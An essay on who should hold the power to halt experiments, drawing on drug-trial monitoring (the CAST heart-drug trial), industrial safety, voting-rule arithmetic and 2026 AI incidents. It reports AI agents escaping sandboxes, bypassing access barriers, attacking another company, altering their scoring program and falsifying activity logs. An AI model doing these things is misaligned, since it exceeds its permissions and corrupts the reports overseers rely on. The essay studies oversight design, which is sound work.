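# Who should hold the authority to halt a frontier experiment

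## What it means to hold the power to stop an experiment

Halt authority is the power to stop an experiment, a training run or a product release. Many more people can only recommend a stop. Hospitals, laboratories, airlines, reactor operators and AI companies have all had to decide who gets halt authority, and they have decided differently. Where nobody decides, it stays with the people doing the work or their managers. These people are usually invested deciders, meaning that they decide whether the work continues and gain in money, career or reputation if it does. People in medicine have long asked whether invested deciders should keep halt authority or hand it to somebody with less to gain, and people in AI have started asking more recently.

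OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a typical case in 2026, when some staff were using an unreleased model under monitoring. The model was built to work alone for very long stretches and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old guess about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In one benchmark test, its instructions were to post its results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way past the barriers on outside access, then posted the results on the public website where entrants to that benchmark normally post, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

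Although the team had a startling result and good reason to carry on, OpenAI paused access after the warning sign. It built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the old misbehaviour, the monitor missed a few cases, all of which OpenAI judged minor, and the company restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks into the restart, it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards. These steps may well have been sensible, but the same company spotted the trouble, judged how bad it was, ordered the halt, set the terms for restarting and decided whether it had met them.

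### Seeing, challenging, recommending and stopping

Someone worried about an experiment can have any of four powers, and an organisation can easily grant a weak one while describing it as a strong one. The first is to see the results, logs or alarms while the work is under way. The second is to raise an objection that the decider must answer before going ahead. The third is to recommend a halt, which takes effect only if somebody else agrees. The fourth is to stop the work without needing anyone else's agreement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) excludes warning, auditing and recommending from its definition of control.

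The passenger alarm on a London train combines two of these powers in one handle, as the legal scholar Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026). If a passenger pulls it while the train is at a platform, the brakes apply. If a passenger pulls it between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides what to do, so the passenger has only recommended a stop. People who can only recommend a stop also have trouble knowing whether anyone has heard them. At Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm as smoke filled a carriage, saw no response, and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track.

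California deliberately separates the power to recommend a shutdown from the power to order one. Since a refinery fire in 2012, the state has required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Clinical trial monitoring committees, too, can generally recommend stopping a trial but not order it.

Having the evidence and the authority still isn't enough if nobody understands the evidence. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms in the control room showed that pressure was rising. The cause was a toxic gas in liquid form, but the operators thought it was condensed water in the pipes, a familiar problem, and four workers died.

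Whoever holds the power to stop an experiment also needs a practical way to stop it. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. For harms such as fraud and deepfakes, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but lacked clear authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and AI agents, there was mostly no practical way to intervene. Changing who holds the power to stop can fix only the lack of clear authority.

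### Who might hold it

The team that made the discovery is the closest to the experiment of anyone who could hold the power to stop it. It sees the evidence first and can act within minutes, but it also has the most to lose by stopping. Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they have a clear rule that they must abandon an unstable landing approach and go around. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which crews did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they had the evidence, the authority, a written rule and their own lives at stake.

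A company can instead let any worker stop the work alone. On Toyota's production lines, anyone may pull the "andon cord" to halt the line without being punished. This approach is better suited to hazards that an ordinary person can recognise than to a subtle statistical signal in a drug trial.

The chief executive, higher up, can halt every team at once but also answers for revenue and for the race with competitors. A safety officer works on risk full-time but usually depends on the chief executive for the job. A board committee of company directors ranks above both, but it can be slow because directors meet at intervals and mostly see what management sends them. Recent American policy has relied on these internal holders of the power. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the September 2026 agreement between the White House and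 six AI companies was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, put the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The closest holder outside the organisation is a committee of experts who do not work on the project. Regulators are further removed, and their powers vary. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to do it. The US environmental regulator can issue its own order under the Clean Air Act, lasting up to sixty days, when going to court is impracticable. Aviation regulators can ground a whole fleet at once. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, Europe on the 12th and the US Federal Aviation Administration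 (FAA) on the 13th, all before investigators had found the cause.

Of those who might hold the power to stop an experiment, a court is the most distant from the work. It normally waits for someone to bring a case, and it relies on what the parties present. More distant holders tend to act more slowly and know less, though the groundings show that a regulator with the power to act alone can move within days.

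### What makes a holder independent

The holder's independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether the evidence reaches them without their having to ask the team for it. Their place on the organisation chart is weak evidence of independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues test for both pay and dismissal by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Their cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off the books of the energy company Enron while Enron paid it millions. For software that could endanger astronauts, NASA requires a separate checking team with its own managers and budget.

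People forget the question about evidence. A government regulator can pass the other three and still depend on the company it regulates for everything it knows. Rosenbacke and colleagues again give the example of the 737 MAX. The FAA had let Boeing check its own aircraft before the crashes, which killed 346 people. AI systems can also tamper with the evidence. During OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026, agents (AI models that use software tools and take many steps on their own) altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. A holder who relies on such logs needs a copy that the system under test cannot alter.

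No holder will pass all four tests perfectly. The people who can interpret the evidence on a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, have often worked for an AI company or will later. Even an independent holder may not act. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

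### Triggers, overrides and mistakes

Six more terms make it possible to compare a halted drug trial with a halted training run.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The evidence or event, fixed in advance or judged at the time, that calls for a halt | Pressure in a chemical plant crosses a set threshold |
| Override | A decision by a higher authority to continue despite a halt or a recommendation to halt | A US court blocks a government moratorium on deepwater drilling in 2010 |
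| Restart condition | What someone must show, and to whom, before halted work may resume | Airlines must complete repairs specified by the FAA before a 737 MAX flies again |
| Signal-to-halt time | The time from the first observable warning to the moment the activity stops | A rider falls on an escalator, and someone stops it more than twenty minutes later |
| False stop | A halt of work that would have done no serious harm | A prankster pulls the alarm on a safe train |
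| Missed stop | A failure to halt work that goes on to do serious harm | The escalator keeps running and the rider dies |

The escalator case is a real one from February 2026, when Steven McCluskey fell at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though riders had no more authority to stop it than they'd had in February.

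Making a stop easier to use also makes false stops more likely. One British train operator counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. The balance is harder to judge with experiments, because the victims of a missed stop can be counted, but people usually disagree about whether a stop was false. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout led to a drilling moratorium in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, but nobody can say for certain whether the moratorium prevented a second disaster.

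That case also shows that an override may not be final. The court objected that the government had treated every deepwater rig as no safer than the one that failed. The government withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that the first ruling applied only to the first order.

Signal-to-halt time depends heavily on when you start counting. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents under test had broken out and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and it moved to shut them down. The response looks quick if measured from that discovery, but engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May without understanding what it meant, and measured from then the delay was about two months. The definition above counts from the first observable warning, so it gives the longer figure. This is a little unfair to the engineers, since warnings look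 clearer in hindsight, but counting from the moment of understanding would leave out the time taken to recognise a warning, which is the most common kind of delay.

### The stages at which AI work can halt

An AI company trains a model by having computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Later in training, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each. Engineers save copies along the way, so they can usually pause a run and resume it later. They then evaluate the model by testing what it can do and how it behaves, ideally in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. Many companies then let their own staff use the model for real work. Finally, a company may release the model to outsiders, either through its own servers, where it can cut off access, or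 by publishing the weights, which nobody can take back.

Each stage can be stopped while the others continue. OpenAI halted internal use of the mathematical model. In August 2026 the newsletter thezvi quoted the reporter Alex Heath on two training halts at the company, a two-week pause for its upcoming model Astra and an open-ended hold on a larger run for a later model. In June, after a government order, Anthropic withdrew two models it had already released.

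The power to stop only a release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came out of an internal test. Halting one part of an AI system also may not halt the rest. Perez notes that an agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. Similarly, OpenAI quickly closed its model's public post, but other entrants had already read it and went on to use the method.

### Six facts to record in every case

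Six facts allow a fair comparison of halts in any field: who had the authority to stop, what they saw, what triggered the halt, how long it took, who could override it, and what a restart required. OpenAI's second training pause of 2026 shows how informative these facts are.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that on 20 September an agent with no permission to use the internet found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI held the power to stop training, and an alert about the breach from its own monitoring triggered the stop. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the alert came within 15 minutes, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)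 also reported a failed kill switch. Nearly all of the delay in stopping the model therefore came after the breach was detected.

Little is documented about overrides. OpenAI's management could presumably reverse its own decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet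 access. By those dates, anyone who learned of the restart from the announcement was three weeks too late to object. There was some reason to want a second opinion, because OpenAI had also chosen its own fixes after the summer's two-week pause, and the September escape came about a month after it announced them.

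## Why take the stop away from the discoverers, and what that costs

OpenAI's staff may have judged every step of that restart correctly. The case for giving somebody else the authority to halt an experiment is that even careful and honest people tend to wait for stronger evidence of danger than everyone else would want when they lose something by stopping. Simple arithmetic shows how much stronger that evidence has to be.

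### The stopping threshold

Suppose stopping an experiment means losing something worth B, such as knowledge, a product or months of work, and continuing it causes harm of size H with probability p. The expected harm from continuing is pH, so someone who counts everyone's interests equally should stop when pH is greater than B, which is when p is greater than B/H. If B is 10 and H is 1,000 in the same units, the threshold is 1%.

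An invested decider also loses something personal by stopping, which we can call b. They lose B + b in total, so they stop only when p is above (B + b)/H. With b at 40, the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. If the real risk is 3%, the expected harm is 30 and the value at stake is 10, so carrying on loses 20 on average. The invested decider carries on anyway, because they would lose 50 by stopping, which is more than the expected harm of 30.

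The gap widens if the decider doesn't count all of the harm. Someone who counts only half of H, perhaps because the victims are strangers or the damage would take years to appear, stops only when the probability of harm exceeds 10%.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, use almost the same b in a model of how drug company managers decide whether to continue a trial. Their b covers skills that would be worth little if the project or the firm folded, but it can also stand for over-optimism about the drug. An over-optimistic scientist with no shares and no bonus would pass any conflict-of-interest check and still set the bar for stopping too high. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, found that people stick with failing plans largely to protect their reputations and relationships,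 and that voters reward leaders who stay committed.

### Do real deciders hold on too long?

The experiment closest to a decision about a dangerous product is a role-play in Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), in which groups acted as the board of a company whose drug, Panalba, was harming patients. None of the 57 groups that played the standard version withdrew the drug, and 79% took active steps to keep it on the market. In a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called that choice irresponsible. The players owned no shares in the company, so the role alone was enough to move the threshold. Armstrong partly blamed the law, which in his reading required managers to consider other people only as far as they affected the stockholders, and so allowed them to leave most of H out of the sum. The players may, however, have been acting out what they thought directors do.

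Most of the other experiments concern wasted money. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a failing project because you chose it. The idea goes back to *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played a finance executive. Half chose which of two product lines would get $10 million of research money, while the rest read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then learned how the chosen line had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two lines. Students whose own choice had failed gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups, those whose own choice had succeeded and those who had inherited a success or a failure, each gave the original choice less than $10 million on average.

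This result has not replicated especially well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever line was doing better. The repeat left out one step, in which Staw's responsible students wrote a short justification of their first choice. That step could matter, because a scientist who has defended a project to funders and colleagues has done something similar. FORRT's replication atlas lists that failure and one mixed result for *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered attempt, found partial support.

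*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and colleagues, 2012), the main meta-analysis of the field, partly supports Staw. In the pooled studies, liking a project from the start, whoever chose it, had only a small effect on whether people stuck with it, too small to explain away the effect of responsibility. But the studies also showed as much escalation among people who had merely been assigned the first decision as among people who had really made it. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) points out that this is a problem for a theory about responsibility.

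Doerflinger and colleagues ran their own tests with real money, using a card game based on poker. In one version, a player who had already bet 50 points could keep the remaining 100 or bet them for a chance at 300, so betting again made sense whenever the chance of losing was below two-thirds. In some rounds the player had made the first bet, and in others a computer had made it, either at random or by playing the odds properly. Players were more likely to bet again on hands they had chosen themselves than on hands either kind of computer had picked, including hands that had probably lost. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) also used real money and found no effect of responsibility, though their players had little way of judging whether the first investment was a good one. The laboratory effect is probably real, but smaller and less dependable than Staw's $13 million suggests.

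Drug companies provide better evidence because they have to decide repeatedly whether to continue. A candidate drug goes through a small Phase I trial, mainly for safety, then a larger Phase II trial for safety and effectiveness, then a very large Phase III trial. Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared small firms, which had only one or two drugs in development and none on the market, with large firms that had many.

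The small firms took 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II within two years, against 45.3% for the large firms, but their drugs then did worse. On average, about 6% of patients in the small firms' Phase II trials had some tumour shrinkage, against 12% in the large firms' trials. Only 8 of the small firms' 59 Phase II drugs moved on to Phase III within three years, against 22 of the large firms' 63. The pattern was most extreme among small firms with plenty of cash, which took about three-quarters of their drugs into Phase II and got just one of those 31 drugs to Phase III. Having money to spend apparently made it easier to put off accepting that a drug was failing.

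The small firms' drugs were no more novel than the large firms', by Guedj and Scharfstein's measure, so their lower success rate doesn't seem to be the reasonable result of taking bigger gambles. The seven that reached the market sold an average of $12.7 million in their first year, against $99.7 million for the large firms' drugs. Experience may explain some of the gap, since large firms have run more trials. Even so, the pattern fits the threshold well. In a large firm, the team working on a drug has just as much to lose, but the decision is made by a senior manager who has a whole portfolio and doesn't much mind which drug goes forward. A laboratory with a single flagship project is in the small firm's position.

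Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, come closer to showing cause and effect. They studied what happened after a trial phase ran late, using data on more than 10,000 clinical trial projects. An increase in delay of one standard deviation cut the chance that a firm dropped the drug at the next stage by 4 percentage points, from an average of 31%. The delays gave firms no good reason to be keener to continue, because they cost money and were unrelated to several measures of the drug's quality. The effect held when they isolated delays caused by hospitals being busy with other trials, and it was twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the delayed phase.

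Gary Cupit, then a vice-president at Novartis, told an audience that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should," according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004). At about $30,000 a day for a drug in trials, the magazine estimated that the extra year wasted $11 million on each failure.

### Bringing in somebody new

If responsibility for starting something distorts the decision about whether to stop it, a newcomer should decide better. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested this on banks, where admitting that a borrower won't repay is the equivalent of stopping. They followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that when senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans.

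The new managers had their own reason to write off the loans, because the losses would look like their predecessors' fault and later results would look better by comparison. The write-offs therefore don't prove that the new managers judged the loans accurately. For a newcomer with such an incentive, b is negative. If b is −5 in the earlier example, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the newcomer stops some things that should continue.

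In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave senior executives a failing product launch and found a strong bias towards carrying on. They then tested five ways of reducing that bias. Giving the executives better information did little, as did asking them to write their own stopping rule at the time of the launch. The most effective remedies were either to commit the executives in advance to a rule somebody else had set or to bring in a new decision-maker when it was time to decide whether to continue.

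Both remedies take some control away from the person who launched the product, but the first, a stopping rule written beforehand, doesn't require involving anyone else. Drug trials use a version of it when, before the first patient enrols, they set a statistical boundary for stopping. Such a rule works only if someone can foresee what the danger will look like. An experiment that turns up something new may never trigger it, and then it matters more who decides whether to stop.

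### The case for leaving it with the discoverers

So far we have treated the probability of harm as known, but in practice somebody has to estimate it, and the people who built the system are usually best at that. They know which alarms go off routinely and which have never gone off before.

The discoverers' knowledge can be worth more than an outsider's neutrality. Suppose the invested decider from earlier, who stops at a 5% risk instead of 1%, estimates risks perfectly. This person's only mistake is to let experiments with risks between 1% and 5% continue. An outsider who correctly stops at 1%, but whose estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, might let an experiment with a 9% risk continue, believing the risk to be 0.9%, and might stop one with a 0.1% risk, believing it to be 1%. Separation helps only if the insider's bias is larger than the outsider's error, and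 nobody has compared the two for a frontier experiment.

Banks face the same trade-off. As Doering (2018) notes, a lender who knows a client personally should be well placed to spot and resolve problems, yet research on escalation suggests that the same closeness can lead the lender to back the client for too long.

Outsiders are biased too, so giving the decision to someone new may replace too much risk-taking with too much caution. A regulator takes the blame if an experiment goes wrong and gets little credit if it goes well. If that regulator counts only a tenth of B, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.1%. Doerflinger's card players showed something like this. They bet too often on bad hands they had picked themselves, but folded too many good hands they had inherited.

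Good projects do die for reasons unrelated to their merits. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* found that when stock markets fell, drug companies abandoned early-stage drugs regardless of quality, because money was harder to raise. No safety authority was involved, but the finding shows how little protection a promising project has against a stop that starts outside the laboratory. Clinging to a project also sometimes does good. Guenzel and Liu found that firms that persisted because of delays were more likely to bring drugs to market for diseases with few or no treatments. The drugs that reached the market this way had slightly more harmful side effects, though the increase was not statistically significant, and the persistence did crowd out new projects.

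Getting evidence is a harder problem. If an outsider holds the stop, the team keeps its private stake and still decides what the outsider sees. Without lying, it can put off an awkward test until after the review or describe an anomaly as a known issue. A colleague who can only give advice may hear about a problem the day it happens, while an inspector who can close the experiment may hear about it a month later in a polished report. Giving someone more power to stop an experiment can therefore leave them with less information about it, unless they can access the data without asking the team.

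The team running an experiment may also fail to recognise a danger. OpenAI's own engineers didn't recognise the first signs of the Hugging Face attack. Knowing an experiment well helps most with familiar faults, and a discovery is by definition less familiar, so the team's advantage over outsiders is probably smallest when the stakes are unusual.

These objections are stronger against excluding the discoverers from the discussion than against taking the final decision away from them, since an outsider can ask the team what an alarm means and then apply a different threshold for stopping. The size of the harm also matters. If a missed stop does a hundred times as much harm as a false one, society can tolerate a good deal of excess caution. But an overcautious outsider could easily do more damage than a scientist reluctant to stop if the worst outcome is a wasted $11 million.

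### How many people should hold the stop

If a laboratory gives five outsiders the authority to halt an experiment, it still has to decide how many of them must agree before the work stops, and this choice can matter more than who they are.

This example assumes that each of the five holders, working alone, would wrongly stop 5% of safe experiments and fail to stop 30% of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can stop the work, a safe experiment continues only if all five leave it alone. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so 22.6% of safe experiments are wrongly stopped. A dangerous experiment gets through only if all five miss it, which happens 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). The figures for the other rules are calculated the same way.

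The last column shows the loss from the mistakes, assuming that B = 10, H = 1,000, and one experiment in a hundred is dangerous. A false stop loses 10. A missed stop results in a net loss of 990, because the harm is 1,000 but the laboratory keeps the 10.

| Who can stop the work | False stops | Missed stops | Average loss per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 30% | 3.5 |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.24% | 2.3 |
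| Any two of five | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| A majority (three of five) | 0.12% | 16.3% | 1.6 |
| All five together | 0.00003% | 83.2% | 8.2 |

Letting every experiment run would lose 9.9 on average, so a committee that must be unanimous to halt an experiment is barely better than having no stop. A majority vote almost never halts safe work, but it lets through about one dangerous experiment in six. Requiring any two holders to agree does best here by a wide margin.

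The ranking depends on how common danger is. Letting any single holder stop the work is the best rule if one experiment in ten is dangerous, while a majority vote is best if only one in a thousand is. The 5% and 30% figures are made up, so this table alone doesn't justify writing "two of five" into a charter. But the rows differ enough that an organisation should choose its rule deliberately rather than default to unanimity because its committees usually work that way.

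Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed the general version of this problem for organisations that choose projects. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one unit's approval is enough. Hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, and which does better depends on the mix of projects on offer. A laboratory where any one person can stop the work is a hierarchy in this sense, because continuing needs everyone's approval. A laboratory that stops only when everyone with the authority to halt the work agrees is a polyarchy, even if its formal management structure is hierarchical.

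### When everyone reads the same report

The 0.24% in the table is too optimistic. It is accurate only if the five holders make unrelated mistakes, but in most laboratories they would all be reading evidence from the same team.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the team's logs don't show the danger, in which case all five holders miss it. To keep each person's overall miss rate at 30%, assume that they also miss 12.5% of the dangers that the logs do show. If any one holder can stop the work, dangerous experiments now go ahead 20% of the time, more than eighty times as often as before. With a majority vote, they go ahead 21.3% of the time. The choice between those two rules now hardly affects missed stops, although it looked important in the table. Adding more holders wouldn't help either, because they would read the same logs. A second source of evidence would help, because if it failed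 as often as the logs but independently of them, both would miss the danger only 4% of the time.

Besides sharing logs, holders who trained in the same field and use the same theory of what might go wrong will tend to make the same mistakes, as will people who talk to each other before voting. At the extreme, five people who read the same chart in the same way have a false-stop rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30% whatever the voting rule, the same as one holder alone, though the laboratory pays all five.

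### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one person act alone has a further drawback, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates with an imagined group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. When several people can each act alone, the person who acts is often the one with the most mistaken view of the benefits. Even if everyone means well, a larger group is more likely to include someone whose judgement is wrong enough to make them act.

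A lone veto has the same weakness. The most anxious of five holders decides for everyone, which produces the 22.6%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise each person to be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can compare evidence with the others first, follow what a majority would choose, or take the fact that nobody else has acted as a sign that they may be wrong. The last option is risky for someone holding a stop, as it was on the escalator near Boston, where each rider could see that nobody else had pressed the button.

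The curse is more serious when it applies to the decision to continue. Suppose that five laboratories can all run the same dangerous experiment, and that each has its own holder with the error rates in the table. The world avoids the harm only if all five stop, so the bottom row applies and at least one laboratory goes ahead 83.2% of the time, even though each holder catches the danger seven times out of ten. A better stop at any one laboratory would barely change the result, which is the reasonable part of the companies' argument against pausing alone.

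## The CAST heart-drug trial and how monitoring committees stop trials

Since the 1960s, medicine has had committees that decide when to call for a trial to stop. A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a small group of outside experts who see a trial's results as they come in and advise whether it should continue. In April 1989, the committee for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) concluded that two popular heart drugs were killing patients. The trial had been meant to show that the drugs saved lives.

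### Why cardiologists trusted the drugs

Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors in the 1980s knew that survivors with more of these beats were about four times as likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats better than older drugs and were easier to tolerate, so it seemed obvious that they would prevent deaths. American doctors wrote 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* (1989).

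The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome people care about. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman, 2006) points out that earlier trials hadn't shown that such drugs prevented deaths. Marketing helped obscure this lack of evidence. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), the cardiologist Maloney wrote that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known tendency to cause dangerous heart rhythms.

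The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, sponsored CAST to settle the question. The trial's design favoured the drugs. Before the main comparison, every patient tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and a newer one, moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue, so anyone whose rhythm got worse never reached the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned the remaining patients to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. They planned to enrol 4,400 people and hoped to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths.

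### What the committee saw

The investigators had planned to test statistically only for benefit. When the monitoring committee first met, in March 1987, it asked for stronger proof of benefit and added a boundary for harm. Nobody expected to need the harm boundary, but the committee had it in place three months before the first patient enrolled.

In January 1988, before any results were available, the members chose to review the results with the treatments labeled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y." Not knowing which was the placebo was meant to keep them objective, but they could ask for the key at any time.

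The first results came in September 1988 and covered 1,147 patients. Three of the 576 people on Drug X had died suddenly, against 19 of the 571 on Drug Y. The drugs were working even better than cardiologists had hoped if Y was the placebo, but they were killing patients if X was. The committee didn't ask which was the placebo, made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months, because it had seen only about 5% of the deaths it expected over the whole trial and the trial was meant to study long-term use. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006) acknowledge in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* that the members also had some reason to believe the drugs would work.

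X was the placebo. The September figures had already crossed the boundary for harm, but they were incomplete. Late reports brought the count for that date to 10 on placebo and 22 on the drugs, which was worrying but inside the boundary. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, it would have had to explain within months why its evidence had weakened.

Masking still looks like a mistake here. A committee can wait for more proof that a drug works, but it should act on weaker evidence that a drug kills, and members who saw only masked labels couldn't tell which situation they were in. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman recommend that a committee learn which group is which as soon as a trend emerges from a meaningful number of events.

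Staff at the trial's coordinating centre, who summarised the data every month, gave the next warning in late January 1989, when they told NHLBI that the gap had widened. NHLBI saw unmasked tables on 13 February, but the committee did not see them until a conference call on 2 March. For more than two weeks, the sponsor knew which group had more deaths and the independent committee did not. The committee members asked staff to check that the treatment codes were right and to search every hospital for unreported deaths. They then waited for their scheduled meeting on 16 and 17 April.

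The checks confirmed the results. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) in the *New England Journal of Medicine* combined the figures for encainide and flecainide. Of the 730 patients taking one of the drugs, 33 had died of a rhythm failure or survived a cardiac arrest, against 9 of the 725 on placebo. Deaths and cardiac arrests from all causes totalled 56 and 22. In the journal's fuller 1991 report, which included the last events, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

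The time from signal to halt was about seven months if counted from the September meeting, or 46 days if counted from the call in which the committee learned which group was taking the drugs. During those seven months, at least 11 more patients on the drugs died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, based on the corrected September count. Some of them would probably have done so on placebo too.

### Carrying out the halt

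The committee could only recommend a stop, and NHLBI had the authority to order one. The committee told NHLBI the same day. DeMets and Friedman write that the investigators heard the next day, though Pink Sheet reported at the time that they heard on 20 April. The manufacturers of the drugs, which about 200,000 people were taking, learned on 24 April. On 25 April officials held a press conference, both companies wrote to doctors, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the drugs to treating life-threatening rhythm problems.

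Many doctors found out from newspapers and frightened patients, and were furious. Maloney describes an emergency resolution by the Ohio State Medical Association asking agencies to inform physicians before the public. The agencies believed that telling doctors separately would have taken months and might have led to deaths.

Withdrawing the drugs too widely was also a danger. Jeremy Ruskin, a member of the monitoring committee, warned in an August editorial against taking them away from patients with sustained rhythm disorders who had done well on them for a long time. Pink Sheet's *FDA Cardio-Renal Advisory Committee Will Review CAST Study* (1989) also quotes him as saying that the trial had "upended old landmarks, challenged our preconceptions". Sudden deaths in CAST continued throughout the ten months of follow-up, which challenged the preconception that these drugs were dangerous mainly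 in the first days of treatment.

Testing of moricizine continued because few patients had taken it and its results were slightly favourable. The committee recommended redesigning the trial before continuing. Everyone in the original trial had received an active drug during the opening period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were killing people in those first weeks. The redesigned trial, CAST-II, gave half the patients a placebo during that period.

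By April 1991, 12 people had died suddenly in the first two weeks on moricizine, against 3 on placebo. This time the committee immediately asked which group was taking the drug. Its members had already seen two similar drugs kill people, but the result hadn't crossed the boundary for harm, and they voted to continue for three more months. By July the count was 15 to 3 and the chance that the main trial would ever show a benefit had fallen below 10%, so the committee recommended stopping.

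### How a monitoring committee works

*Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012) reports that the investigators, the funder or a steering committee usually monitored earlier trials, often with the results widely known. This began to change with the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of five drugs in 8,341 heart attack survivors that started enrolling in 1965. The National Heart Institute, NHLBI's predecessor, wasn't sure how to oversee such a large trial, so it commissioned a report from a panel led by Bernard Greenberg.

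The Greenberg Report of 1967 called for a way to end trials early and for a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the trial. It also said the Institute should end a trial only if outside consultants recommended it. That rule limited the sponsor's power to stop a trial, whereas the usual worry is that people invested in a trial will keep it going. Monitoring committees became independent only gradually. When the Coronary Drug Project set up a safety committee in 1968, most of its members worked for the Institute or helped run the trial, and one statistician came from outside.

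A modern committee usually has three to seven members, including doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Some also include an ethicist or a person with the condition. Committees typically meet every six to twelve months and can hold a call in between if something looks wrong.

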